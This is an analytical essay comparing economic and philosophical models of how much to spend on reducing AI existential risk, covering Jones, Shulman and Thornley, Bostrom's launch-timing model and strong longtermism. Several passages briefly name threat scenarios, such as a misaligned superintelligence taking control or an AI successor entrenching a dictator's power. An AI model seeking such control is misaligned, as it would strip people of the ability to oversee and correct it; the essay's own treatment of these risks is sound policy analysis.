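The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption. On the right side, −p′(x) is the amount by which one more dollar of safety spending reduces the chance of extinction, V is the value of the remaining life, and β discounts that value by 1% a year. Safety spending should increase until the last dollar spent on it does as much good as one more dollar of consumption.

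In the main case, Jones assumes a 1% extinction risk, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a full year's GDP halves the removable part, spending a second year's GDP halves what remains of it, and so on. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. When T is ten years, Jones reduces the value of a life by a quarter, because a typical 40-year-old with 40 years to live will by then have only 30 left.

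| Case | Optimal spending per year | Total, in years of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Risk comes after 5 years | 16.9% of GDP | 0.85 |
| Risk comes after 10 years | 15.8% | 1.58 |
| Risk comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 2.04 |
| After 10 years, counting one future generation | 29.5% | 2.95 |

As the date moves further away, the total rises, but the yearly share falls because society has more years to pay. In the last row, the future generation is as large as the present one, and each member counts twice as much as a living 40-year-old because a newborn has a whole life ahead.

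Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks from zero to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in 33% of the runs it was zero. Counting one future generation raised the average to 18.4%. Allowing risks of up to 10% instead, without counting future generations, raised it to 20.7%. In this model, uncertainty about the size of the risk can therefore matter as much as whether people not yet born are counted.

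The best amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones tests for this by multiplying three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the number of years of spending (10), and the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). The result is 3, and the best amount would be zero if it were below 1. The result would fall below 1 if the original risk were 0.1%, or if spending were a fifth as effective.

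### A problem with the units

The main result is hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones uses. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years reduces the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction of 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 per person. But average consumption is $56,000 a year, so giving up 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $88,000. The programme therefore costs well over twice as much as it is worth by ordinary cost-benefit standards.

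The cause appears to be that the model treats ten years of consumption as one unit but values a life at 180 single years of consumption. This makes safety look ten times too valuable in the ten-year case. If both quantities are measured in years, the first dollar of safety spending buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend in Jones's main case is zero. The best amount is also zero when the risk comes after 5 or 20 years, and it would be zero in well over half of the simulation runs.

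The next table repeats the ten-year calculation with consistent units and three levels of risk. Everything else is as Jones assumes.

| Extinction risk without spending | Counting only people alive now | Adding one future generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 4.9% of GDP a year |
| 5% | 8.3% | 22.3% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 29.5% |

So Jones's 15.8% would be correct if the risk were ten times as large as he assumes. Some experts think it is that large. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. His conclusion that society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year holds at these estimates even without counting future generations, but not at his own cautious figure of 1%.

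The correction also makes the choice of whom to count more important. At a risk of 1%, counting one future generation raises the recommended spending from nothing to about 5% of GDP a year. At 10%, it roughly doubles a budget that is already huge. People who think the risk is high can therefore agree on a large programme whatever they think about future generations, but for people who think it is low, the decision to spend anything may depend on whether they count those generations.

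### Shulman and Thornley's cheaper programme

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular set of measures would be worth its cost to the United States. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the risk over the next hundred years, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

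The measures include better protective equipment, vaccines for the most threatening virus families, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms agreements, and research on AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley estimate that together they would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest official value of a statistical life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the government pays all the costs at the start but gets the benefits only after ten years, discounting at 7%, the highest official rate, lowers the benefit to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, comfortably more than the cost.

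These assumptions are deliberately unfavourable to the programme. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. This estimate also leaves out foreign lives and smaller disasters, although preventing another Covid-19 might be enough to cover the cost of the pandemic measures.

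The result depends on the ten-year delay, however. If the same $400 billion bought the same reduction in risk for a catastrophe 50 years away, the $1.27 trillion benefit would shrink to about $43 billion at a 7% discount rate, $290 billion at 3% and $470 billion at 2%. Only the 2% rate would justify the programme, and many of the people it saved would be people who have not yet been born.

Shulman and Thornley spread Ord's 10% risk of an AI catastrophe evenly over the century, so they put the risk in the next decade at only about 1%. Ord's figure combines a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives within about a century with a 20% chance of disaster if it does. Anyone who accepts that 20% but sees a 50% chance of human-level AI within ten years would put the whole 10% in this decade, while anyone sure that it is 50 years away would put almost none there. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that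 the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade off but, unlike Jones, do not calculate the result for different dates.

### How much safety money can buy

Shulman and Thornley recommend spending far less than Jones does. Their package costs about 0.14% of American GDP a year, less than a hundredth of the 15.8% in Jones's main case. But they expect the first dollars to achieve much more. Under Jones's assumptions, $400 billion would reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley expect from their package. Some of the difference arises because they consider a larger total risk from three sources, but most of it comes from their greater confidence that the measures would work.

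Neither assumption has much evidence behind it. Jones chose his as a plausible middle value and varied it widely. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit what is known about ours, and suggest that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one of them. That reduction of 0.1 percentage points sounds modest, but it is about a twentieth of the risk they estimate for the decade. To be worthwhile for living Americans alone, the package would have to remove at least 0.077 points. If the true risk were a tenth of their estimate, that would be over 40% of it, which seems a lot to expect from these measures.

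The AI part is easier to justify because it costs at most $10 billion of the total. On the same cautious assumptions, it pays for itself if it reduces the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the median sceptic gave a 1% chance of mass death from AI before 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.13% per decade, and the $10 billion would have to remove only about 1.5% of that risk to pay for itself. Most of the sceptics expect the danger to come later, which weakens the argument, but a moderate AI safety budget can be justified even with considerable doubt about the risk.

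In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides responding to Jones, the economist Danial Lashkari questions whether surveys can supply reliable probabilities at all. Respondents tend to overestimate small probabilities, and their answers depend on the wording. Shulman and Thornley themselves note that in an earlier survey, machine learning researchers gave implausibly different answers to slightly different questions. This doesn't show that the risk is low, since people can also underestimate it. But a government that commits several per cent of GDP based on these surveys is taking a much bigger gamble than one that spends $10 billion over ten years.

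Lashkari also doubts that society can choose its spending on safety separately from its development of AI. Most proposals for reducing the risk affect how fast companies can build and deploy their systems, so they can delay AI's benefits as well as require spending on salaries and computers. Jones leaves out this delay by assuming that AI will be developed and asking only how much to spend on making it safe. Delay can also mean that people alive today die before AI produces better medicine, a harm that Nick Bostrom weighs in his work on when to launch advanced AI.

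### What governments pay to avoid extinction

Governments may be unwilling to pay as much to prevent extinction as they pay to prevent the same number of ordinary deaths. Chevalier (2025) examines this possibility in *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's paper, using American spending on defence against asteroids. In 2022 NASA changed a harmless asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it, which showed that the technology can work.

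She estimates that about $3 billion of spending reduced the ten-year chance of a devastating impact on the United States by 0.0012 percentage points. With 340 million people at risk, that is about $0.75 million per life. Jones's benchmark for a life ten years from now is $7.5 million, ten times as much.

The comparison is rough. Chevalier's total counts asteroids that could destroy a city as if they would kill the whole population. Including only those that might end civilisation raises the figure to about $1.2 million per life. But the work should continue to protect people after the first ten years, so a longer consequence horizon would lower the figure again. Either way, the government seems to have paid much less than its own rules for valuing lives would support.

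Chevalier offers two explanations. People may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, in which case Jones's method overstates what they would want to spend. Or they may find it hard to judge very small probabilities and so put little pressure on politicians. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, which fits the second explanation better.

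Countries can also benefit from protection that others pay for. A safety rule for American cars mostly protects Americans, but preventing human extinction protects everyone. Chevalier found that hardly any country outside Europe and the United States spends a meaningful amount on protection from asteroids. The problem may be worse for AI. If the United States slows its own development, a rival may speed up to take the profits, and Americans will get less safety from slowing down than they expected.

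Shulman and Thornley's calculation partly avoids this objection, because the package is worthwhile for the United States in their calculation even if no other country contributes. They see cooperation as a reason to do more. A measure that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail their cautious test for one country, but could pass if several countries shared the cost.

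### What longtermism would add

Shulman and Thornley think that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one based on the enormous value of all future generations. Their main reason is that the best measures for protecting the future, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, also protect people alive today. The remaining options cost more and achieve less, partly because each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. For example, if safer laboratories and better detection would each halve the risk of an engineered pandemic, whichever comes second removes only half as much risk as it would have alone.

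Longtermism would still add some measures to those that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. The clearest example is a refuge in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. It would save very few people alive today, so it does badly in an ordinary analysis, but it could prevent a permanent collapse. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should fund refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the annual total would be $1.65 billion.

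Counting future generations would also change the order of the risks. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that it permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%, because survivors would probably recover. He puts the chance of such a permanent disaster at 3% for engineered pandemics and 10% for AI. Nuclear war is therefore a major priority for people who care about deaths in this generation but a much lower one for people who care mainly about the distant future, while AI comes first for both groups.

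Shulman and Thornley accept that a strong longtermist policy would require more spending than theirs, but they object that it would impose extreme costs on living people for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject it. This is a good argument about what a democracy can do, but it doesn't show that the extra reduction in risk is unimportant, since a longtermist could consider even a tiny reduction worth a great deal.

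### Harms that the calculations leave out

Neither paper compares AI catastrophe with near-term harms, although the method allows it. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, a 1% chance per decade that AI kills at least 5 billion people amounts to an expected loss of about 1.9 million American lives per decade. At $7 million per life, that is $1.3 trillion a year before discounting. Fraud, discrimination, job loss and other near-term harms would have to cost the United States more than that to rank higher. With the sceptics' estimate of 0.13% per decade, the threshold falls to about $170 billion a year.

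Saeri and colleagues noted that some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year worldwide, so near-term harms might pass the lower threshold if there are enough of them or if they grow quickly. There is no good estimate of their total cost. Discrimination and loss of trust are much harder to price than stolen money, and an analysis that leaves them out will rank near-term harms too low.

Ranking risks by total harm could also give a different order from ranking them by how much harm a given amount of spending would prevent. If $1 billion would prevent $5 billion of fraud but only $2 billion of expected losses from catastrophe, a government should fund the work on fraud first, even if catastrophe is by far the larger risk. Shulman and Thornley's method suits such comparisons because it weighs each measure's benefits against its costs, but it requires estimates of both for every measure.

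Lock-in is harder to include. In Jones's model, people either die out or go on to enjoy the rest of their lives, and Shulman and Thornley count only catastrophes that kill billions. A permanent dictatorship that killed few people would therefore add almost nothing to the losses in either calculation. Lashkari raises this problem when he asks about catastrophes that do not end in death, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of economic and political power.

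An economist could put a price on each year of lost freedom, but a standard discount rate would then remove most of the loss to later generations from the total. Freeman and Groom think analysts should instead handle irreversible outcomes, including extinction and lock-in, with a "real options" approach, which places a value on keeping a choice open until more is known. For example, a government might pay to delay giving an AI system control of its courts or army, because it could still hand over control later but might never be able to take it back.

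## Two papers by Nick Bostrom: the same risk judged for all future people and for those now living

Nick Bostrom has twice weighed the cost of delaying advanced technology against the safety that a delay might buy, with very different results.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth delaying technology by more than 10 million years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counted only people alive now and found that launching superintelligence could raise their life expectancy even if it would probably kill them all. The conclusions differ because he counted different people, not because he had become more optimistic about the risk, since the later paper considers risk levels from 1% to 99%.

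### Counting every possible life

In the 2003 paper, an existential risk is one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. To estimate that potential, Bostrom considers the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. With a new population every century, each second of delay in settling it would prevent more than ten trillion lives. Computers that simulate human minds could support far more people, and each second of delay would then prevent about 10²⁹ lives.

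Despite these numbers, Bostrom puts reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up progress, because a delay loses only a small part of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. If the settled supercluster would last a billion years with a steady population, a year's delay would lose a billionth of the total. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would save 1% of the total in expectation, as much as avoiding 10 million years of delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the equivalent delay would be even longer. The number of people cancels out of this comparison, so only the length of the future matters.

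Strictly, "astronomical waste" refers to the loss from delay, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* explains. This is the smaller of the two losses in Bostrom's argument, but many writers use the phrase to mean the larger one, the loss from extinction.

The argument requires distant lives to count almost as much as present ones. Bostrom thinks it could still hold with some discounting, but it fails at an ordinary constant rate. At 3% a year, postponing the whole future by four months lowers its value by 1%, so cutting risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about four months instead of 10 million years. Even at 0.5%, the UK Treasury's figure for pure time preference, it justifies only about two years.

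In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also considers the person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live to see the supercluster settled, they would each lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom puts that in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, which makes existential risk very important but not overwhelmingly so. If some people alive today might survive long enough to benefit, they also have a strong interest in faster technological development, because they could die of old age first. He thought it unreasonable to put the chance of anyone surviving that long below about 1%. In the later paper, he works out how much speed that interest would justify.

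### Where the 97% comes from

Opponents of superintelligence often compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous heart operation, since a patient who refuses the operation will still die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and illness, and he expects that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths.

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of just over 30. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for another 1,400 years on average.

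Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching now raises life expectancy, compared with never launching, if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

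Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because it leaves out more radical possibilities, such as copying minds onto computers. But the 97% figure depends entirely on a treatment that stops ageing, and no existing treatment comes close. The 33% figure is more informative for anyone who doubts there will be one, and it is still a higher risk than most people would expect to be acceptable when judged by their own survival.

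### How long to wait

A government could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's timing model, people's annual chance of dying is 2.5% before the launch and 0.07% afterwards. Safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year.

In one example, a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and the risk falls by 10% a year. Launching now gives each living person a 50% chance of reaching the long life. After one year, the launch is 55% likely to succeed but 2.5% of people have died, so each person's chance is 0.975 × 0.55, or about 54%. The chance peaks at 64% after 9.4 years, the best launch date in the model. By then the risk has fallen to 19%, but 21% of the people alive at the start have died. After 20 years, the launch is much safer, but so many people have died waiting that the chance is back down to 57%.

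Bostrom's equations reduce to a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r + ρ)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk (0.105 for a fall of 10% a year), and ρ is the discount rate. With no safety progress and no discounting, the formula gives 97% again.

The table shows the best delay when the initial risk is 50%. In the last two columns, life after the launch is better as well as longer.

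| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3%, life twice as good | 3%, life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 0.1% | Launch at once | 142 years | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
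| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.4 years |

Without discounting, an early launch is favoured when safety progress is very slow, because waiting adds little safety, and also when it is very fast, because people soon have most of the safety they can get. The longest waits are favoured when the rate of progress is between these extremes.

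The rate of safety progress therefore matters a great deal, but there is hardly any evidence about it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, a company that devotes all its computing power to safety halves its monthly risk in 2.9 months, which is equivalent to a fall of about 94% a year. At that pace, the best delay in Bostrom's model would be between one and two years. The comparison is rough because Gan's risk is spread over time, while Bostrom's comes all at once.

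Bostrom also considers changes in the speed of safety progress. He expects progress to be fastest after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help them. With an initial risk of 50%, the best pause at that stage ranges from under four months to about four years across his eight scenarios. In several of them, it is also best to reach that stage sooner. His phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" describes getting to that stage quickly and then pausing before wide deployment.

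### Too many deaths in the early years

The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A constant 2.5% annual chance of dying gives the right average of 40 remaining years of life, but it puts too many deaths in the early years, because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion people.

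With a death rate of 0.8% before the launch, the best delay in the 50% case is about 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is about 6% instead of 19%. The true figure for the delay is somewhat below 20 years, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. A person-affecting view would still favour launching within a generation, but offers much less support for hurrying than the table suggests.

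The same assumption makes the longest waits hard to interpret. In the model, 3% of the people now living would still be alive after 142 years. In reality everyone now living would have died by then, so for anyone who counts only existing people, waiting 142 years is the same as waiting forever.

### Why discounting can delay the launch or hasten it

When the launch affects only how long people live, discounting always favours waiting, because a launch risks the next few decades for centuries that mostly lie far in the future. At 3% a year, an expected 40 years of life are worth about 18 years today, and an expected 1,400 years are worth only about 33. Discounting therefore reduces what success offers from 35 times as much life as people already have to less than twice as much, which makes the case for taking a large risk much weaker.

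This is why the advice in the table's first row changes from launching at once to never launching. With no safety progress, a 3% rate lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%, which is below the 50% risk that people face.

Bostrom's 3% is only pure time preference. It leaves out the growth part of the Ramsey formula, and he models the chance of dying separately. At the Treasury's 0.5%, the limit would be 81%, so launching at once would still be best. Never launching would be the better choice only for someone with a much stronger pure time preference.

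Discounting can instead shorten the best delay if life after the launch is also much better. Waiting postpones that improvement, which matters more to someone with a high discount rate. If life becomes ten times as good and the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.1 years without discounting and 4.1 years at 3%. In this case, discounting starts to shorten the delay once life after the launch is about a quarter better than life before it.

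The reversal also occurs only if safety work reduces the risk over time. If the risk never falls, the only choice is to launch now or never, and discounting then lowers the acceptable risk however good life becomes. So two people who disagree about the discount rate can't tell which of them should prefer an earlier launch until they settle how good they expect life to be afterwards.

### What Bostrom does and does not claim

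Bostrom originally planned to include an impersonal analysis, which would also count people who might never exist. He left it out because the paper was already long, and warns that he might never write it. He also says that the calculations do not support any particular policy by themselves, and lists ways a badly designed pause could backfire. For example, development could move to less cautious countries or to the military, or a temporary ban could become permanent.

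In the working paper version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the version he posted on the discussion site LessWrong, he calls this only "plausible". "Plausible" fits better because the result depends on a treatment for ageing that does not exist and a rate of safety progress that nobody knows.

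The model also has only two outcomes, in which everyone either dies or lives much longer in good health. Several readers on LessWrong objected that AI could instead leave a small group with permanent power over everyone else, who might live for centuries in servitude. Longer lives would make this kind of lock-in worse for the people trapped in it. Others asked why everyone would receive the new medicine. If only a few rich people did, average life expectancy would hardly rise, and most people would have taken the risk without benefiting.

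### A certain death for 97%

A footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that the risk of catastrophe can also mean the expected share of the population that dies. One reader used this to compare two cases. Suppose someone could give 3% of people another 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. In expected years of life, this is the same as launching superintelligence with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Nearly everyone would find the first proposal monstrous, so the reader argues that they should reject the second as well. For anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the launch is worse, because in the first case the surviving 3% could have children.

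Bostrom replied that the simple model shows when life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to say the model makes a 97% risk acceptable. The later models add considerations such as people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are the same. He added that some people object to such unequal outcomes.

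The first part of this reply is fair, but the problem remains. In the 50% case, launching is still the better choice under the timing model at a risk of 19%. By the same equivalence, that is like accepting the certain death of 1.5 billion people out of eight billion. The appeal to inequality also, oddly, counts in favour of the option that might leave nobody alive. A better answer is that killing people differs from exposing them to a risk. Governments accept some deaths when they build roads, and nobody considers that murder. But roads kill a tiny fraction of their users, and the risk here is thousands of times larger.

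### Living people who care about their descendants

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected, in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thought that wishes about the world's survival belonged in the impersonal analysis.

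That second answer is less convincing. As another participant pointed out, the wish for humanity to continue can belong to a living person, so a person-affecting view that respects what people want would have to include it. Such a view can leave that wish out only if it counts nothing but people's own welfare.

How much this matters depends on how strongly people hold the wish. One participant argued that it is weak, citing falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Another replied that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years. Neither argument rests on very direct evidence, since people have few children for many reasons and nuclear waste is a small item in any budget.

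Even modest concern for future generations delays the launch considerably. A reader who reprogrammed Bostrom's model asked what would happen if people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the launch moves from eight months away to 11 years. The sacrifice is easier than it sounds, because people would still expect to live for about 1,000 years. With an initial risk of 50%, the same sacrifice moves the launch from 9.4 years away to about 20 and lowers the risk from 19% to 6%.

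### Häggström and the question of consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström sharply criticizes the paper. He credits Bostrom with shaping his views on AI and is dismayed that a leading advocate of reducing existential risk has published what he considers an argument for rushing ahead. He accepts that Bostrom states the limits of the analysis, but calls the statement "a kind of deniability clause". He holds authors responsible for which analysis they publish first, especially if the next may come too late. He also worries that the heads of AI companies will use the paper to justify what they already want to do.

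Häggström also argues that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He does not require everyone to agree, which would amount to a permanent ban. Bostrom's paper does not discuss this, although the surgeon in its analogy would need the patient's consent.

Bostrom had answered similar complaints from Kulveit and others on LessWrong. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is the right one overall, but that it might be one of several ethical theories that share influence over a decision in a "moral parliament". He added that philosophers often study such theories one at a time. On the surgery comparison, he said that an analysis of the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision but does not determine who should make it.

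This is a reasonable defence of the paper as philosophy. Häggström's point about consent still stands, and Bostrom strengthens it by showing that the best date differs between people. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. In the 50% case, with the risk falling by 10% a year, the best launch date is about four months away for someone with ten years left to live and almost 13 years away for someone with 60. Because there is only one launch, any date exposes some people to a risk they would have good reason to refuse.

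### One estimate of the risk, several launch dates

Bostrom has not published the impersonal analysis, but the reasoning in his 2003 paper is easy to apply to the same case. If the future could last a billion years, a year's delay loses almost none of its value, so it is worth waiting until the risk is nearly zero. The table below assumes a 50% risk today that falls 10% a year, with no discounting. The rows for living people use Bostrom's constant death rates.

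| Whose interests count | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| A living person with 10 years left | 4 months | 48% |
| The average living person | 9.4 years | 19% |
| A living person with 60 years left | 13 years | 13% |
| Living people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations | 20 years | 6% |
| Everyone who might live in the next billion years | 169 years | About 1 in 100 million |

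The last row assumes that nothing else threatens humanity during the wait. If other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year and superintelligence would remove them, the best delay would fall to about 38 years. Someone who counts all future people may therefore also have reason to limit the delay, but would still wait about four times as long as the average living person in Bostrom's model.

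Two people can agree that AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone if it is launched today, and on how quickly that chance is falling, but still prefer launch dates more than a century apart because only one of them counts people who do not yet exist. Better forecasts would not resolve their disagreement.

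## Longtermism: what happens when the horizon has no end

A planner who counts everyone who might ever live has no obvious year at which to stop. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its strong form holds that the long-run future is the main consideration in many important decisions, including how a society spends its money and which career a person chooses. On that view, misalignment and lock-in would rank far above discrimination, fraud and job loss as AI risks, unless those near-term harms also have lasting effects.

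That ranking depends on the possible size of the future, but also on how long humanity is likely to last after the present danger and whether anything people do now will still make a difference in the far future. If extinction remains a serious threat in every century, preventing it in this one achieves much less than longtermists usually suppose.

### From a vast future to AI safety

In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define the far future as everything more than about 100 years away. They claim that in the most important decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the next 100 years.

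The longtermist argument starts from the premise that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens, as Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley put it in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. This means that the rate of pure time preference is zero. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument. At the UK Treasury's 0.5%, a life 1,000 years away counts for less than 1% of a life today.

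The next step is to estimate how many people are still to come. If 10 billion people live in each century and humanity lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, there will be 10¹⁴ future lives. Settling other planets or creating conscious digital minds could make the number far larger. Because Greaves and MacAskill average over all possibilities, unlikely ones can account for most of the result. A 0.01% chance that humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the average. They use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and repeat the calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who distrust such scenarios.

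A large future matters to a decision only if people can predictably affect it, and the effects of most actions fade. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for "persistent states", conditions that last an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. They also describe two others that advanced AI could cause. A misaligned superintelligence could take control, or an authoritarian leader could use AI to defeat every rival and then hand power to an AI successor that never dies.

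Finally, they compare how many lives the same money would save if spent on malaria bednets or on reducing AI risk. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. The spending would therefore lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. The table shows how many lives they expect each $100 to save or add.

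| Use of $100 | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets, counting only near-term benefits | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

AI ranks first in every column, and on the smallest estimate of the future population it is the only one of the three long-term causes that beats bednets. Its lead over asteroids and pandemics comes from the estimates of risk and cost, because all three rows use the same future populations. The AI estimates are also the weakest, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for them. If the risk were only 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of it, $100 would save 0.001 lives on the smallest population estimate, fewer than bednets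 would. They consider that combination of figures unreasonable but accept that others will disagree.

Their figures also assume that hardly anyone is working on the problem. In 2020 the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it. Governments and companies have since become much more involved, so an extra $100 probably achieves less now. But by the estimates in the left-hand column, spending on AI safety could become a thousand times less effective and still do more good than spending on bednets.

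Longtermists have another reason to favor AI over the other causes. Preventing extinction matters greatly for the far future only if it is good that more people come to exist, which many philosophers dispute. But a world under a misaligned AI or a permanent dictator might still have a huge population, and on most moral theories it is better if those people have good lives. This will not convince someone who holds a strict person-affecting view, since almost any major policy changes who is born. Greaves and MacAskill reply that such a view would also remove most of the reason to fight climate change, because most of its expected victims are not yet born.

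### What becomes of present harms

Strong longtermists can accept that present harms are large and still hold that the far future matters more. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million is worth as much as saving a million people today. A campaign against AI fraud that did as much good as saving a million lives would therefore only match a reduction in extinction risk too small for anyone to measure.

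On these premises, the harms of today's AI matter mainly for their effects in later centuries. Suppose two programmes against biased hiring software do equal good this decade, but one also establishes a legal principle that protects people for the next thousand years. A longtermist will rank that one far higher, almost regardless of how many job applicants each programme helps now. The ranking of today's injustices would depend largely on whether they could become lasting inequality, a question that Prunkl and Whittlestone raised.

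Greaves and MacAskill think it unlikely that the best way to help people now is also the best way to help people in the far future, since that would be a suspicious coincidence. The abstract of an earlier draft of their paper suggested that "for decision purposes, we can often simply ignore shorter-run effects", as quoted in the commentary *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*. The 2021 version is more cautious. It recommends looking at far-future effects first, and its central comparison leaves out options that do more harm than good in the near term. Greaves and MacAskill also deny that the argument could justify atrocities, partly because some moral constraints hold no matter how much is at stake.

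### If every century is dangerous

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney begin the standard argument for longtermism with the claim that nuclear weapons, AI and biotechnology make the risk of existential catastrophe worryingly high. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that a higher risk usually makes prevention less valuable, although the opposite seems natural. He based his analysis on a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and developed it further in *High risk, low reward*.

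Suppose each century of human life is worth v, and humanity has the same chance r of dying out in every century. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the first is worth v(1 − r) in expectation, the second v(1 − r)², and so on. This endless series adds up to

v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, the terms are 0.8v, 0.64v, 0.51v and so on, which add up to 4v. A future with no fixed end is therefore worth only as much as four centuries that are certain to happen, because most of the later centuries will probably never happen.

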